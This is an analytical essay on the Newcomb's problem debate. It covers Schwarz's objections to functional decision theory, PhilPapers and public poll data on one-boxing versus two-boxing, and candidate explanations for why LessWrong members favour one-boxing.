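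By this point some participants thought they were arguing only about the word "rational". Both sides agree about who gets rich, what one should do beforehand and what causes what. But another commenter pointed out that the two sides would act differently if they met Omega. That seems right, since they can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to take the $1,000.

### Schwarz's cases against one-boxers

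Schwarz is an outsider to LessWrong who admires many of Yudkowsky's posts. He recommended that the journal let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit the FDT paper after major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that whether followers of FDT do better depends on how one measures success. They may get better options over a lifetime, but they often do worse with the options in front of them. For example, someone who sees $1,000,000 in a transparent box gets more by taking both boxes.

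In his first example, a person can avoid ruin by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. FDT may tell her to refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since she is already being blackmailed.

A defender of FDT replied in the comments in 2022 that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough compared with the blackmailer's error rate. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin would cost $100,000, and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one in 100,000 of those who would refuse. This makes the example much less damaging to FDT. Schwarz answered that cases are still possible where the blackmailer is that reliable and FDT recommends refusing to pay $1.

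In Schwarz's second example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, and he is worse off than a follower of CDT. One commenter objected that followers of FDT and CDT aren't facing the same problem here, because only the FDT follower's existence depends on what FDT recommends. Another said that the father can't have been in the same position unless his own existence also depended on what FDT recommended. Schwarz pointed out that the man only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

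Schwarz's simplest case, "Newcomb's Revenge", comes from a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes look the same, but a demon has worked out what the person would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem. The demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and leaves it empty if she would take only one. Everyone should take both boxes in this new game, and when they do, those who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000 and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

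Yudkowsky and Soares had already discussed a game like this in the FDT paper. They call it unfair because it punishes people for what they would do in a different problem, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people do in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz sees no important difference, since in both games the money goes to people with a certain disposition. The games do differ, because a person can avoid losing in Newcomb's problem by choosing differently in that problem. But a causal decision theorist will say that the prediction has already been made by the time the person chooses, and the choice can't affect it, so this difference doesn't settle the disagreement.

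In 2023 a commenter gave the more practical answer that life is full of situations like Newcomb's problem, because people judge others' character when deciding whether to trust them, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that such situations may be common only if one assumes that people care about nothing but money, pleasure or prison years, and that real people also care about integrity and one another. To build a successful agent, he would give it CDT and concern for others, which would be enough to make it cooperate in many cases where selfish agents betray each other. The defender who had answered him about blackmail objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy, and makes it impossible to test a decision theory separately from the agent's goals.

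*Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), a blog post openly hostile to LessWrong, argues that the problem has no bearing on real life. It says that a version by the LessWrong member SilasBarta misses the essence of the puzzle, that one by the philosopher Arif Ahmed leaves the person with no real decision to make, and that one by the philosopher Terry Horgan leaves a real decision but could never occur in the real world. If the post is right, one-boxers can't defend their choice by pointing to its everyday benefits, but they could still be right about what to do if Omega did appear.

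## How philosophers answer, and what may explain the gap

Among professional philosophers, two-boxers outnumber one-boxers, and among specialists in decision theory they do so by about three to one.

### The PhilPapers Surveys

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey in 2009 and 2020. In 2009, 931 faculty members from 99 philosophy departments took part. Shulman reports in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* that 292 (31.4%) accepted or leaned toward two-boxing, 198 (21.3%) accepted or leaned toward one-boxing, and 441 (47.4%) gave another answer. Of the 31 decision theory specialists, 19 favoured two-boxing and 8 favoured one-boxing.

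The 2020 survey covered many more departments. Of the 1,071 philosophers counted for Newcomb's problem on its *Survey Results* page, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% one box. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that among 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one box.

The apparent rise in one-boxing from 21% in 2009 to 31% in 2020 comes from a change in how the percentages were calculated. The 2009 figures include everyone who took the survey, even people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. The 2020 figures exclude those people, who made up 714 of the 1,785 respondents, more than for any other main question. With them included, 19% of philosophers favoured one box in 2020 and 23% favoured two.

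To compare the two years fairly, PhilPapers uses similar sets of highly ranked departments and counts the answers in the same way. One-boxing fell from 21.3% to 20.1%, and two-boxing from 31.4% to 31.2%. PhilPapers also calculates a "swing", which measures each answer against the average across all answers to a question, so that a general rise in "other" responses cancels out. The swing was half a percentage point toward two-boxing. Among people who took both surveys, there was no swing.

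The table leaves out everyone who didn't choose a side.

| Group | People who chose a side | One-boxers' share |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2012 | 804 | 90.3% |
| LessWrong census, 2013 | 1,155 | 89.7% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 75 | 53.3% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 490 | 40.4% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 741 | 44.4% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 27 | 29.6% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | about 45 | about 22% |

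Philosophers as a whole lean only mildly toward taking two boxes. The majority answer on LessWrong has a far larger lead, and it also exceeds the lead among specialists.

### What other people answer

Answers from people who are neither philosophers nor LessWrong members help explain the gap. Nozick reported in 1969 that his friends and students split almost evenly, and that each half thought the other was being silly. When the Guardian put the problem to its readers in 2016, 53.5% of 31,854 votes were for one box.

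*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews older results and adds two experiments. One of the older results comes from readers who wrote to *Scientific American* after Gardner's column. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study, with 19 people. Shafir and Tversky worried that participants might imagine their choice could change a prediction already made, so in 1992 they made the predictor a computer program that worked from a database.

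In the new experiments, participants imagined being on a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether they will take it. If it predicted that they would refuse, $1,000,000 went into their bank account before the show. The machine has made two million predictions without a mistake. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing, and taking it is equivalent to two-boxing.

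| Poll or experiment | People | One-boxers' share |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| Guardian readers, 2016 | 31,854 | 53.5% |
| Game show, Mechanical Turk participants | 99 | 84.8% |
| Game show, Prolific participants | 92 | 33.7% |

The last two results are surprisingly far apart for such similar experiments. The researchers had changed three things. They recruited people through Prolific instead of Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about contestants before the show. They asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants also had to work out what they would win if the machine were wrong.

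The researchers think the extra questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked, yet most of their participants still took one box. In the researchers' view, people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal. Thinking about the machine's possible errors reminds them that the money is already either there or not, so they switch to two-boxing.

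That may be right, but the experiments can't show which of the three changes was responsible. A one-boxer could also object that the extra questions drew attention to outcomes that had never occurred in two million predictions. And both samples were highly selected, because the researchers excluded about 71% of participants, many of them for wrong answers to comprehension questions.

The people who took the $1,000 don't seem to have reasoned like causal decision theorists. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal decision theorist should hope to learn that she refused the $1,000, since that would mean she was almost certainly rich. Yet 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the Prolific study preferred to learn that they had taken it.

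Oesterheld and Treutlein's collection of polls shows a pattern similar to the table's. Philosophers, especially specialists, favour taking two boxes by a substantial but not overwhelming majority. Most other groups are more evenly split and lean toward taking one box, and the polls with the most respondents are the closest to even.

If the Guardian's figure is the right baseline, philosophers in 2020 were 9 percentage points below it and LessWrong members about 37 above it, so most of the gap would come from something unusual about LessWrong. If the Mechanical Turk figure is the better baseline, LessWrong members would be nearly typical, and most of the gap would come from something unusual about philosophers. The first explanation is more likely because the Guardian's poll is by far the largest and fits best with Nozick's impression, though its voters chose to take part and may not have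 been typical either.

### Yudkowsky's influence and like-minded readers

In *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, Shulman asked LessWrong members what caused the difference. One commenter answered that Yudkowsky had argued forcefully for one-boxing, and that most philosophers hadn't first heard of the problem from him. Readers who had absorbed his other essays on winning would feel that something had gone wrong if they left with $1,000.

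Shulman also said that almost every LessWrong post on decision theory had either argued for one-boxing or assumed it, and that most readers had less philosophical training than the academics who favored two-boxing. He thought opinion might shift toward two-boxing if academic decision theorists argued for it there, or if there were less social pressure to one-box.

Self-selection is also a plausible explanation for a 90% majority. Yudkowsky's essays may have attracted people who already favored one-boxing more than they persuaded others. One commenter had come across the problem elsewhere and already thought one-boxing was obvious before the essays "clicked". The commenter suspected that many people who stayed on the site had had the same experience.

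Some of the other polls in Oesterheld and Treutlein's collection also found very large majorities for one-boxing, apparently among people much like LessWrong's readers. The member who summarised the collection couldn't tell whether LessWrong had influenced these people or whether people of this sort tend to one-box anyway.

Another commenter proposed testing the two explanations by putting the problem to people who resemble LessWrong members but have never read about it there. Influence would be the better explanation if they split like Guardian readers, and self-selection would be if nine in ten took one box. The census totals can't replace this test because they don't separate members who learned about the problem on LessWrong from those who already had a view.

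One suggested reason members might agree is that many think of themselves as Bayesians, meaning they try to reason by updating probabilities on evidence. A commenter argued that the usual Bayesian method for choosing an act is close to evidential decision theory, so anyone who identifies as a Bayesian is already partly inclined to one-box. But causal decision theorists update on evidence too, so being a Bayesian doesn't by itself favour one-boxing.

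### Philosophical training

In the 2009 figures, the share of one-boxers falls from 53% among undergraduates to 40% among faculty and 30% among specialists. One would expect this pattern if studying philosophy, especially decision theory, persuaded people to take both boxes.

The undergraduate figure is weak evidence, however. Of 217 students, 114 said they weren't familiar enough with the problem to answer, and only 75 chose a side. Even if those 75 were a random sample, the true share of one-boxers could easily be from about 42% to 65%. The students also weren't followed over time, and those who later became professors might have favoured two boxes from the start.

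People who answered in both 2009 and 2020 showed no swing, which suggests that if training changes minds, it mostly does so before people become faculty members. It is also possible that people who find causal reasoning natural are more likely to specialise in decision theory.

The 2020 results by field don't show a simple pattern. In the highly ranked departments, only ancient Greek and Roman philosophy (41% to 29%, with 17 people) and aesthetics (29% to 21%, with 14) favoured one box. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, whose author is a firm one-boxer, suggests, with little confidence, that people in such fields answer more like the public because they have had less contact with the culture of analytic philosophy. By that reasoning, philosophers of gender, race and sexuality should also have favoured one box, but they favoured two by 54% to 23%. The paper also notes that with groups this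 small, a single email discussion among colleagues could have changed the result.

Philosophical training could explain much of the difference between philosophers and the Guardian's readers, but it can't explain the difference between those readers and LessWrong members, since most people in both groups have no such training.

### Programs that read each other's code

Shulman also considered computer science, where researchers study "program equilibrium". People submit programs to play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. A program might cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies will then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a program that defects, because the other program would then defect too.

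Someone used to such examples may naturally think of a choice as the output of a program that others can inspect. One commenter had dismissed Newcomb's problem as a contrived trick until thinking about AIs that could accurately simulate a person. Shulman guessed that new graduate students would move toward one-boxing if they read this work, but he doubted that the work could produce a nine-to-one majority.

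There is good reason for that doubt, because a player who submits a program causes her opponent's program to respond to it, so a causal decision theorist can also recommend the cooperative program. The examples don't show that a person whose code has already been read should leave $1,000 behind.

There is little survey evidence on whether thinking about computers leads to one-boxing. The published census results don't compare programmers' answers with other people's. Of 18 philosophers of computing and information surveyed in 2020, 50% favoured two boxes and 22% favoured one. That counts slightly against the idea, though a philosopher of computing may never have written a program that had to predict another program.

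Some people trace the disagreement to personal identity instead. Someone who identifies with her algorithm might see the predictor's model as another instance of herself, while someone who identifies with her body would see it as separate. But decision theorists, the specialists most inclined to take both boxes, were closer to the algorithm view than their colleagues. In 2020, 67% of 18 decision theorists held that personal identity is psychological rather than biological, compared with 44% of philosophers generally. Either the explanation is wrong or decision theorists haven't applied their view of identity to Newcomb's problem.

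### Theism and one-boxing

In the 2009 survey, most theists who chose a side took one box, while atheists leaned toward two. LessWrong members are mostly atheists, so if they followed the same pattern, they would lean toward two boxes. Shulman noted that two-boxing also correlated with physicalism about the mind and other views popular on the site.

Commenters suggested psychological reasons for the link. One thought that atheists and philosophers are more likely to see themselves as rational, and that two-boxing appeals to such people because one-boxing feels like magical thinking. Another said that two-boxing means relying on one's own power to act, while one-boxing means submitting to a superior being. Neither had evidence, and the self-image theory fits LessWrong especially poorly, since its members think of themselves as rationalists and one-box anyway.

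The link is also weak. The correlation between atheism and two-boxing was 0.125 across 655 philosophers, so belief in God accounted for less than 2% of the variation in their answers. It can't explain why most LessWrong members one-box, but it does show that the views they share with most philosophers don't lead to one-boxing by themselves.

The 2020 results also suggest that one-boxing philosophers may well have reached their answer through different reasoning from LessWrong members. A commenter on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* listed the groups in which one-boxing was at least as common as two-boxing. Among communitarians in political philosophy, 84 took one box and 67 took two. Among virtue ethicists, 112 took one box and 100 took two.

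### What people thought the question meant

Part of the gap might arise because the two groups are answering different questions rather than disagreeing. Philosophers may be saying which choice is rational, while LessWrong members may be saying what they would do with so much money at stake. One of Shulman's commenters suggested something similar, that most people ask which answer is more logical in the abstract, while LessWrong members ask what they should do to win.

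The PhilPapers question can be read either way. PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* gives the 2009 version as just "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", and the 2020 survey kept that wording. Other questions in 2020 were more explicit. Philosophers had to say whether they would enter the experience machine, which would give them any experiences they liked, and what one *ought* to do in the trolley problem.

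No one seems to have asked philosophers both questions about Newcomb's problem, so it isn't clear how many would answer them differently. This explanation doesn't explain much of the LessWrong result, because Shulman's confidence poll suggests that most voters weren't just being careful with a large prize.

People may also have disagreed about the facts of the case. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites an argument by the philosopher Dilip Ninan that anyone facing the boxes should give some small probability to her choice affecting what is in them. If she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it does, then even under causal decision theory she should take one box. Specialists are trained to accept the problem as described. Casual readers may not, which could make them look like evidentialists when they only doubt the description.

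### Whether specialists should change a one-boxer's mind

Shulman one-boxes, but he thought the philosophers' answers gave him reason to re-examine his view. Specialists have studied the arguments for years, and the more expertise a group has, the more it favours taking both boxes. In most subjects an outsider would take that pattern seriously.

Specialists' views would matter less if people became specialists because of the views they already held. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in philosophy of religion who chose a side believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Few atheists on LessWrong would treat this as strong evidence for theism, since believers are presumably more likely to study religion. If they dismiss these specialists on these grounds but defer to decision theorists, they need some reason to think that decision theory is different. The surveys don't show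 whether people's views or their specialism came first, so they don't provide one.

The dialogue *Newcomb University* satirizes the specialists. In it, a professor of causal decision theory who is an expert in avoiding electric shocks keeps putting his fingers in outlets and getting shocked, while children, animals and first-year students leave the outlets alone. The joke works only for readers who already accept that bad results discredit a way of choosing, which two-boxers deny.

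At least one LessWrong member has gone further and treated philosophers' two-boxing as a reason to trust them less about free will. Experts can't correct anyone who reasons this way, because every disagreement counts against the expert.

How much the specialists' majority should matter depends largely on how independent their opinions are. Suppose each specialist is only 55% likely to be right, but they all reached their views separately. About 35 chose two boxes in 2020 and 10 chose one. That difference of 25 would favour two-boxing by (0.55 ÷ 0.45)²⁵, or roughly 150 to 1. A reader who had been 99% sure of one-boxing should then be only about 40% sure.

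But specialists read the same papers and often learn from the same teachers. If their answers amount to only five independent opinions, split in the same proportion, the evidence favours two-boxing by less than 2 to 1, and the reader should still be about 98% sure. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. Members who said in Shulman's poll that they were 99% confident should therefore have been at least a little less confident, unless they had already taken the specialists into account or had good reason to think them biased.

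This need not change their choice. A one-boxer who hedges between theories, and whose confidence in one-boxing falls to 40%, should still take one box if the opaque box could hold at least two and a half times as much as the transparent one.
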